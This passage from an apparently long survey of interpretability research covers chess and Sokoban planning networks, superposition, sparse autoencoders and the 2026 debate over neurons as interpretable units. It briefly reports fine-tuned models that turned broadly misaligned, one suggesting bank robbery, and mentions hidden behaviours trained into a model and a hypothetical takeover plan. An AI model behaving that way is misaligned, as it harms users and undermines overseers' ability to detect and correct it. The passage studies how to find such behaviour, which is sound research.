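Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads whose attention follows the legal moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the information that the rook heads carried from the rook's landing square to every square except the one it came from. In 60 percent of puzzles, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. A memorised pattern is a less natural explanation here, because the rook heads seem to compute what a rook could do from a square it hasn't yet reached.

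Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, given the landing square of the first. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe on a network with random weights. This is weaker evidence than the interventions, because if the network only recognised a familiar checkmate pattern, its activations would probably also reveal which square the rook had to reach.

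The results depend on the kind of puzzle. In 83 percent of the filtered puzzles, the opponent captures the piece on the square where it has just landed, usually because the solution starts with a sacrifice. The effects were generally much weaker in the remaining puzzles, where removing the single entry in L12H12 had less effect than removing all the others. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in some complex positions, and they did not test whether it compares different lines.

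### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted puzzles by where the pieces land. Each type's label numbers the landing squares in order of appearance, so 112 means the first two moves land on the same square and the third on another. Head L12H12 mattered most in puzzles of type 112. In puzzles of type 123, where all three landing squares differ, no single head had a strong effect.

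The same dependence appeared further ahead. Patching the fifth move's landing square had hardly any effect in 11233 puzzles but a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the player loses a piece on the third move's square and then moves elsewhere, as in the 112 puzzles but two moves later. L12H12 responded to this pattern wherever it occurred in the line. Cruz takes this as evidence of a general mechanism, and reusing one component at different depths does look more like an algorithm than a list of memorised positions. But the mechanism seems general only for one kind of exchange. L12H12 also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, mattered more in longer lines that didn't.

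Cruz reports that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, which includes four moves by the player. The evidence for the seventh move is weak. In about 2,200 longer puzzles, probes were less accurate for moves further ahead, and for the seventh move they were only somewhat better than probes on a random network.

To test for alternatives, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave about half the probability to each of two good first moves. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often increased the odds of the first move in the other. This suggests that the network holds information about both lines, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. But it doesn't show that the network compares them, because when two moves share nearly all the probability, anything that makes one less likely makes the other more likely. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments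 can't determine whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

### Reading a move from every layer

Patching shows which activations matter, but not which move the network would have chosen partway through its computation. The logit lens, which the writer nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020, gives a provisional choice for each layer. Every layer adds to the same lists of activations, so a researcher can take the lists after any layer and pass them to the part of the network that normally turns the final lists into an output.

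Sandmann and colleagues adapted the method to Leela, which rescales its lists after every addition. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero but kept the rescaling. They trained nothing new, so the lens had no chance to learn to imitate the network's final answer. But the output stage had received only finished lists during training, and its readings from unfinished ones could have been meaningless. To check, the researchers had the readings from different layers play against each other:

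| Move read after | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14, the normal output | 2268 |

Strength rises quickly at first, hardly changes between layers 5 and 10, and then rises steeply. The readings are clearly meaningful, but until around layer 12, a layer's ranking of the moves has little in common with the final ranking. In one puzzle, the network's provisional choice was a queen move before the first layer, then a capture, then a check, then a rook move, and finally the correct knight sacrifice. The earlier choices all lost, but each followed a recognisable rule of thumb, and the rules became more sophisticated in later layers.

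### Solutions found and then lost

Sandmann and colleagues collected the 8,648 puzzles that Leela's network solves midway and then gets wrong, using almost the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the full network to give more than 50 percent probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier correct moves had been played. The network could therefore continue every winning line, although it failed to find the first move.

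In 87.3 percent of the puzzles whose solutions were lost, the player had to sacrifice material, and 76.9 percent of the correct moves were checks. The network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3 percent of cases. The middle layers may have been right by luck, because a layer that simply favours checks and captures will solve some puzzles of this kind without any look-ahead.

To find out, the researchers repeated the three tests from the earlier study. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. Removing the single entry in L12H12 again reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. In one mate in two, this removal lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8 percent to 1.0 percent. A probe for the third move reached 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on puzzles the network solved. So look-ahead seems to have worked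 much as usual.

The point at which the solutions disappeared is also evidence against luck. In 63.4 percent of the puzzles, the correct move was still on top after the attention part of the last layer, so the MLP that follows must have displaced it. But the move didn't always depend on look-ahead through L12H12 to stay on top. Among puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move led at the second-to-last layer, removing the entry displaced the move in only 29.9 percent. In the rest, other routes or simpler preferences were enough to keep it there.

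In 97.0 percent of the lost puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network had chosen. Each position was evaluated in a separate forward pass. The figure therefore shows that the network can usually rank the two positions correctly when it receives them as input, but not that this judgement was available within the pass that chose the move. The result is consistent with the tournament by Ruoss and colleagues, in which Leela solved more puzzles with its value output than with its policy output.

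The concept scores that Sandmann and colleagues calculated for each layer suggest a reason for the failures. Earlier layers favoured attacking moves, while later ones put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers then tested whether this caution caused the losses by steering:

h′ = h + α · n · g

Here h is the list of activations in a layer, n is its average size, and α sets the strength of the push. The vector g has length 1 and points in the direction that most increases the final output's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers calculated g from ordinary positions, not puzzles. A negative α makes the network less cautious.

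With α = −0.5 in layer 13, the network solved 71.7 percent of the 8,648 puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000, it solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6 to about 92.5 percent. Pushes in random directions had much less effect. Caution is therefore very probably part of why the network rejects these moves.

It is less certain that caution overrides a finished calculation. With the same push, the network also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the push did more than release answers the network had already found. It made the network's play more aggressive in general, and puzzles tend to have aggressive solutions. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't describe how the weights produce the caution.

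The caution is also useful in most games. The last layer, where most of the solutions disappear, adds almost 600 Elo points. With the search code on, the engine needed more search to recover the lost solutions when the last layer guided it than when the second-to-last layer did. The last layer helped on puzzles that the network already solved.

### Plans in a network that pushes boxes

Researchers have described learned planning in more detail in Sokoban. In the standard test levels, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight area with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the level impossible. Most of these studies use a network based on a 2019 design by Guez and colleagues. Its three layers run three times for every move, and it carries activations from one move to the next, so unlike Leela's network, it can continue working on a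 plan over several moves. It learns only from rewards, without any search code or simulator.

Guez and colleagues argued that the network plans, partly because it solves more levels when it has to wait before its first move. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, six idle steps raised the success rate by 4.7 percent. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence inside the network. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

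To look for plans, they trained a probe to predict the direction in which the player would next push a box off each square, if at all. The probe read only the 32 activations that a layer stores for that square, and it did far better than a probe that received the board itself. The predicted pushes usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. Taufeeque and colleagues used a similar probe to predict box movements about 50 steps ahead with more than 90 percent accuracy.

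Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short route. On the short route's squares, they added the direction that the probe associated with "never". On one square, they added the direction that pointed along the long route. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route:

| Edited route | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
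|---|---|---|---|
| The player's own | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| A box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |

On simple levels built for the experiment, edits of similar size in random directions succeeded between 4 and 34 percent of the time. On hard standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues redirected a box as intended in 49.3 percent of cases. In some of the failures, the edited plan would have left the box stuck against a wall, so the network had good reason not to follow it. The success rate rose to 82.5 percent when the researchers counted an edit as successful if it worked for any of the three other directions. Once they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

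### How the box-pushing network extends a route

Probes can find a plan without explaining how the network makes it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) went on to study the weights. The network has 96 channels across three layers, and each channel holds one number for every square. The paper found that 59 of these channels store routes. If the "box right" channel has a high number on a square, the network plans to push a box on that square to the right. A person can read this without a probe.

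In each layer, the new numbers for a square depend on the old numbers for that square and its eight neighbours. Routes develop through four operations:

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets activate the first few squares of possible routes beside them.
2. Other weights extend each route. For a route to the right, some activate the next square to the right, which extends it forwards from the box. Others activate the next square to the left, which extends it backwards from the target. Weaker weights allow turns, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it.
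3. Walls produce negative numbers. The weights that extend routes also carry these numbers back along a blocked route and erase its last part, so another route can grow.
4. If two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The researchers tested these operations by interfering with them. When they made the numbers at certain walls positive, the planned route went straight through the wall. When they removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active. Clearing the information that the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the success rate by 57.6 percent, while clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because clearing a random 37 of the route channels still reduced the success rate by 41.3 percent.

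This account comes closer to passing the four tests than any concept-based account of a chess network. It describes many of the steps, and the researchers used it to improve the network without retraining it. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, and long routes on bigger boards tended to become unstable. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 stabilised the routes, and the network solved a 40×40 level. But the researchers could not find a meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. They analysed one network closely and then found the same main mechanisms in four others.

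Whether the process counts as search depends on what it means to evaluate a plan. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate and compare plans, because they couldn't find a value stored for each one. The later study found competing routes and a mechanism for choosing between them. But a route's strength doesn't reflect its length, even though every extra step reduces the reward. The network usually takes the shorter route because its two ends meet first. Taufeeque and colleagues could make the network take the longer route by delaying the shorter one.

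They consider the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. That is reasonable if competition between routes counts as evaluating them. Someone who expects a planner to estimate how good each plan is and choose the best will find the claim too strong.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann et al., 2024) describes a simpler search procedure in an even smaller network, a transformer trained to find a path through a small tree of connected points. The transformer works backwards from the goal towards the starting point, roughly one step per layer, so its number of layers limits how far it can trace a single chain. Jenner and colleagues cite this result as a reason to think that Leela might contain similar algorithms, but they warn that chess would be much harder to explain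 in the same detail. Repeating a short rule solves much of the problem in both the tree task and Sokoban, but no such rule is known for choosing a good chess move.

### General search, narrow look-ahead or many heuristics

Leela's network does not appear to contain a general search. Roughly 2,000 of the 8,648 puzzles it failed were mates in two, which a program that examined all short lines would not miss. The heads that carry information about future moves also depend heavily on where the pieces land and whether the line ends in checkmate.

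Heuristics based only on the current position are also an unlikely explanation, because they would not easily account for the effect of blocking the rook heads at a square the rook hasn't reached, or for L12H12 having the same role at different depths. But a heuristic can involve a future move. For example, a network might learn that a sacrifice is good if it opens a line on which a rook can give mate. With enough rules like this, each applying to many squares and several depths, the difference between heuristics and look-ahead becomes mostly a matter of wording.

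The evidence fits narrow look-ahead best. The network seems to compute a few moves of certain forcing lines and combine the result with general preferences, such as caution. How much this contributes to ordinary play is unknown. Jenner and colleagues kept only 22,500 of their 900,000 puzzles, mainly because the weak network could already solve many of the others. Cruz suggests testing positions unlike those in training, or chess with slightly different rules. If the same heads still carried the right information in those tests, the case for a general method would be much stronger. Ruoss and colleagues' network, which is a different one, did poorly in Chess960, and that is a reason for caution.

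Finding an algorithm inside a network doesn't establish that the algorithm decides the output. Someone who knew only about L12H12 and the rook heads would reasonably predict that Leela's network plays a mate in two whenever those heads have identified it, but in the lost puzzles they would be wrong. Predicting the move also requires knowing how strongly the last layer favours safe play and in which positions this outweighs the look-ahead, and nobody has yet worked that out from the weights.

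## The units of a language model: neurons and features

The box-pushing network had parts that researchers could name, such as its "box right" channel. Language models are much larger, and researchers disagree about what their parts are. Many neurons in the MLP layers, the obvious candidates, seem to respond to unrelated things, so from 2023 much of the field studied features instead. Features are directions or units in a network's activations that stand for an identifiable property. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a detour. Cammarata had helped produce the original evidence against neurons.

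### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

To find out what a neuron does, a researcher can run a large amount of text through the model and collect the passages on which the neuron is most active. Sometimes the passages share an obvious theme, such as being in French, but one neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that browsers send to websites. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

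If the neuron in the language model is active, the text may be Korean or a citation, and a researcher has to look at other neurons to find out which. Removing the neuron could also damage several unrelated abilities.

Early attempts to label neurons in bulk went badly. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. That year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI used a language model to write descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. About 1.7 percent of them were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

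### Superposition

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates two ideas behind it. One is that a network represents properties as directions in its activations. The other is that it can hold more of these directions than there are dimensions, or separate numbers, in its activations.

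*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a 2023 essay, gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts. Suppose the five concepts' directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart, in the order dog, apple, heart, ship, invoice. The network measures how strongly a concept is present by taking the dot product of the two neurons' activations with that concept's direction. The dot product of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them.

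| Concept being read | Reading with only "dog" active | Reading with "dog" and "heart" active |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Ship | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Invoice | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only "dog" is active, its neighbours "apple" and "invoice" still get readings of 0.31. The network can remove this interference by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero, which leaves only "dog". But when "dog" and "heart" are active together, their sum points in the direction of "apple", and the same procedure leaves only "apple", which wasn't active.

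This arrangement is useful only if the concepts rarely occur together. If each of the five appears independently in 1 percent of texts, two or more appear together in only about one text in 1,000, so the network can represent three extra concepts and rarely make a mistake. If each appears independently in half of all texts, two or more appear together 81 percent of the time, and the arrangement is useless. Superposition therefore requires features to be sparse, meaning each is usually inactive.

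Interference also shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. Two random directions in n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is 0.016 for n = 4,096. A model of that width can hold far more than 4,096 directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, although the small overlaps add up when many features are active at once.

The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore examined the output layers of four families of real language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. Each token has its own direction in the output layer, and the overlap between these directions shrank in proportion to 1/width. Some overlap was inevitable because these models have tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand dimensions, so the regular way it shrank is more informative than its presence.

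This result is about the lists that pass between layers, so it doesn't settle whether the neurons inside an MLP mix unrelated things. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds that a neuron may look polysemantic because it responds to a concept the researcher doesn't know. Someone who has never studied thermodynamics might see no theme in the inputs that activate a neuron for entropy.

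### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features overlap, researchers need a way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. The original model doesn't change. The process has four steps:

1. Input. Researchers run text through the model and record the list of activations x at one place in it, for each token. In Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token.
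2. Encoder. The autoencoder calculates a strength for every feature in its dictionary, which might contain 131,072 of them: f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is inactive unless its weighted sum exceeds a threshold.
3. Decoder. It tries to rebuild the original list from the strengths: x̂ = W_d f + b_d. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, with length 1. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results.
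4. Loss. A training program adjusts both W matrices and both b lists to reduce L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i. The first term measures how far the rebuilt list is from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many features.

The constant λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Suppose the autoencoder could rebuild a list with a squared error of 2 by using features with a total strength of 30, or with a squared error of 5 by using a total strength of 10. With λ = 0.1, the more accurate version has the lower loss (5 against 6). With λ = 0.5, the sparser version does (10 against 17). Researchers choose λ, and they can't find the right value by measuring the model. Many newer autoencoders have no penalty on total strength and instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

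The loss does not reward features for being understandable to people. Researchers hope that the concepts a model actually uses also give the most concise description of its activations. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, since a feature for cats in a small dictionary may split into features for particular breeds in a larger one.

A transcoder is a related network that predicts an MLP's output from its input through a few active features. It therefore approximates a step of the model's computation, whereas an autoencoder only reconstructs the activations at one point. Researchers use transcoders to trace circuits through several layers.

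### Labelling a feature and testing the label

After training, features are numbered columns without names. To label one, researchers usually give a language model the passages on which the feature is most active and ask what they have in common. A second model can then test the label by using it to predict which new passages activate the feature, or how active the feature is on each token.

A label's score depends heavily on which passages are used to test it. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers thought meant "God". The feature might also activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. A test that compared only its strongest passages with random text would give the label a high score even if this were so. A stricter test would include passages that activate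 the feature more weakly and near misses, such as passages about monks or sunsets.

Steering tests how a feature affects the output. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) examined models that were trained to give bad advice on one subject, such as car maintenance, and then behaved badly on others. Asked for ways to make money quickly, one of these models suggested robbing a bank. The researchers used an autoencoder on GPT-4o to look for features that became more active after such training, and found several for what they called a misaligned persona. Pushing activations along the direction of one of these features made the bad behaviour worse, and pushing them the opposite way suppressed it. This is much stronger evidence of what the feature does than a plausible label, although the direction could also affect other behaviour.

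### How much an autoencoder leaves out

An autoencoder never rebuilds activations perfectly, and the missing part may contain information the model uses. To measure the effect of this error, researchers replace the original activations with the rebuilt ones, run the rest of the model, and compare its loss with the loss it had before the replacement. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next.

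Many papers convert the result into a "loss recovered" score:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 10.0 if researchers replace the activations with zeros and to 2.4 if they use the reconstruction. The score is 7.6 divided by 8, or 95 percent. It is that high mainly because replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss so much. With the reconstruction, the typical probability of the correct token still falls from about 14 percent to 9 percent.

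In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of forum comments, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. Studying circuits requires autoencoders in several layers at once, which could make this worse. Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, agreed that the usual score gives misleadingly big numbers. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought the conversion to computation was hard to do properly, and that autoencoders could still be useful despite their errors. Both points seem right. An autoencoder that misses much of what a model computes can still help researchers find one mechanism behind a behavior, but it can't establish that there are no others.

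Autoencoders trained on the same model also find different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose compared training runs that differed only in their random starting values. For autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent of the features were shared between runs. Each run may have found a different sample of a very large set of real features. A researcher who finds no feature for deception, say, can't conclude much from that, because another run might have found one.

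In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights. The random models had learned nothing, yet in many settings their features did about as well on automatic label tests as those of the trained models.

A random network still receives real text, so its activations contain scrambled information about which tokens are present. An autoencoder can recover some of this information as real features, even though training didn't produce them. Bricken and colleagues had already tried a random one-layer model and found mostly features for single tokens, without the more abstract features of the trained model. In a later version of their paper, Heap and colleagues recommended using random networks as a routine control and measuring how abstract the features are.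 This answers much of the objection, provided that researchers run the control. An average label score on its own is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary probe on the original activations worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request absent from its training examples. Probes that used only a few autoencoder features did distinctly worse on these new kinds. So did a probe on the rebuilt activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information the task needed. The team then made this line of research a lower priority.

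The main reply is that the comparison favours probes, which are built for cases where researchers already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples. An autoencoder may be more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, as in OpenAI's search for what had changed in its badly behaved models. This supports using autoencoders as a source of hypotheses, but does not show that they can provide a complete list of a model's concepts. Researchers still train autoencoders for recent models, and the library Neuronpedia lists sets for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

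### Cammarata's return to neurons

By 2026 some researchers were reconsidering whether they needed a second network. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons were as sparse as autoencoder features, and they traced circuits using neurons directly. In an essay published on 15 October, Cammarata argued more broadly that the classic evidence for superposition in neurons had been misread and that people could understand most neurons in current models.

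He began with the cat-and-car neuron. He looked again at pictures he had seen hundreds of times, asked what single thing the neuron might detect, and concluded that it was a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it doesn't respond to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

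The new label is better than "cats and cars" for predicting what activates the neuron, since someone who had only the old label would not expect a pool table to do so. But Head Topics also reports a revision of 30 October, in which Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V is their common feature. A bare V on a white background therefore might not activate it strongly.

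Cammarata also reinterpreted the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found that a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They assumed that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit in which one does.

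InceptionV1's last layer was the messiest, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to the network's architecture. He reports that with ordinary later improvements, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a neuron covered a broader category, such as many kinds of car, rather than a mix of unrelated things. This is his best evidence against superposition in that network, because under superposition, neurons should respond to more unrelated things when there are fewer of them.

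*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) had reached a different conclusion about the original network. Its autoencoders found curve detectors that were not apparent from individual neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. The two findings are partly compatible, because an autoencoder with a large enough dictionary could split a V-shape neuron into pointed cats and pointed cars even if every later part of the network treated them the same. But the missing curve detectors suggest that some useful units extend over several neurons.

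### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses related to its earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its first and last uses were unrelated.

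Under superposition, a network packs unrelated things into one neuron because they seldom occur together. Many other packings would have worked as well, so the contents of a neuron reveal almost nothing. Under recursive generalization, each use of a neuron grew out of an earlier one, so a researcher should be able to watch the steps during training and find a connection between the uses. Cammarata says this has held wherever he has looked.

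*I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, quotes one of his harder cases. A neuron in a leading language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and encoded web addresses. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr", and translating the Bengali revealed a similar connection.

However, a determined observer can find a connection between almost any two things. He describes another neuron as tracking a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative, which combines a feeling, a price and a comparison. If descriptions can be this elaborate, the requirement that a neuron represent "one concept" is weak. A description becomes convincing if someone writes it from one set of passages and it then predicts how the neuron responds to others.

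### Why 1.7 percent did not become 90 percent

Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

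A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's range. Neurons in most current language models multiply two weighted sums of their input. One sum acts mainly as a gate that lets the signal through. The other can be positive or negative, so the neuron can push its output in two opposite directions. A neuron with one job on each side would count as two poles with one job each.

| Figure | Model | What researchers counted | When a unit counted |
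|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | 307,200 neurons | An automatic description predicted its activations well |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | 500 sampled neurons | It had one main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | It had one main job |

The first two figures concern the same model with the same weights, so the difference between them must come from better tools for writing descriptions or from a different standard of success, and the standard did change. In 2023, a language model had to use the description to simulate the neuron's activations, and the project compared the simulated activations with the real ones. A neuron with one main function could still fail this test if its description was vague or didn't cover its weaker activations. Sampling error explains little of the difference, since for 500 neurons it is only about four percentage points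 either way. *I Can See Everything* also concludes that the figures don't show a like-for-like jump from 1.7 to 90 percent.

Cammarata says his figures are rough. The share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures depends on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing, and on how weak an activation one includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly for sea voyages in general and for steam engines. For strong activations alone, he puts the share closer to 97 percent, based on small samples. He included an overall figure partly because early readers felt lost without one, and asks people to treat it as a rough guide.

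### Objections to the essay

Some readers took the essay as a historic breakthrough, but most of the specialists quoted in the press were less enthusiastic. Nanda called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thought Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him.

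Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were right. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that people may understand some of what a neuron does without ever being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. To take a deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The underlying problem is serious because GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and there are far more combinations of three or more.

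Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports two harsher judgements. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent don't directly contradict each other, because researchers could know the main function of most neurons and still know very little about what they do together. Cammarata acknowledged that it was an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some people had taken his claims too far.

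### Measurements of what neurons do

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026), provides some of the measurements needed to resolve several of these disputes. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that divides its MLP neurons into groups called experts and runs only a few groups for each token. Its five authors, all from Goodfire, include Cammarata.

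They first tested whether weak activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero in each forward pass. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent, which makes it more reasonable to judge neurons by their strong activations. Bushnaq's warning still applies, though, because a small rise in a good model's loss can correspond to a large amount of training computation.

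They then looked at how earlier neurons activate a neuron and how later ones use its output, and grouped its uses into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron's main mode was for Colorado, but it also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Grouping uses this way is a better way to decide what counts as one job than asking whether a person sees a common theme, because it depends on what the network does with the activation. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

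AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. In a test of these descriptions, a model given only the description could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. But the passages used for comparison were random, and a passage about Colorado is easy to distinguish from a random one. Comparing it with passages about Utah would be a better test of whether the description is precise.

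In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and measured how much of the damage simulated activations could undo. For strong activations, the simulation undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so their descriptions worked for inputs the agents had not been shown.

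In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied neurons by their outputs. An MLP neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. The activation can change the size and sign of the result, but the list is the same for every input. In at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

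One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the token "John" more likely both in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output has an obvious function, which an automatic description of the inputs had missed. Facts were spread over many neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But most of the neurons involved represented something related to the fact.

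In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers, Shone and Dunlap, tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a limit also seen with autoencoders. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model.

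### What a named unit explains

Good labels for neurons or features pass parts of the four tests when the tests are applied to single units. People can use the labels to predict when a neuron will fire, and can sometimes change the model's behaviour by steering a unit they have named. The labels help much less in predicting the model's answer, just as the named terms in Deep Blue's evaluation helped little in predicting its moves.

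Labels are also least reliable in the situations where failures are most likely, because researchers derive them from the texts they happen to run through the model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the two Goodfire texts, points out that people wanted interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has yet seen. If a neuron has a second use that appears only in such situations, those texts will not reveal it. Similarly, ordinary games did not reveal KataGo's fault with rings.

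In Sokoban, the channel names became an explanation once researchers had also read the weights between the named channels. They still need to do the same for the "John" neuron. From its name, a person can learn that the neuron makes "John" more likely, but not how the model recognised a question about the fourth Gospel, which other neurons supported the answer, or why "Luke" scored lower.

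## Language-model abilities traced to mechanisms

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers have traced circuits for arithmetic, factual recall and rhyme in models ranging from single-layer networks to commercial chat assistants. The most complete account is of a very small transformer that can only add two numbers.

### Addition on a circle

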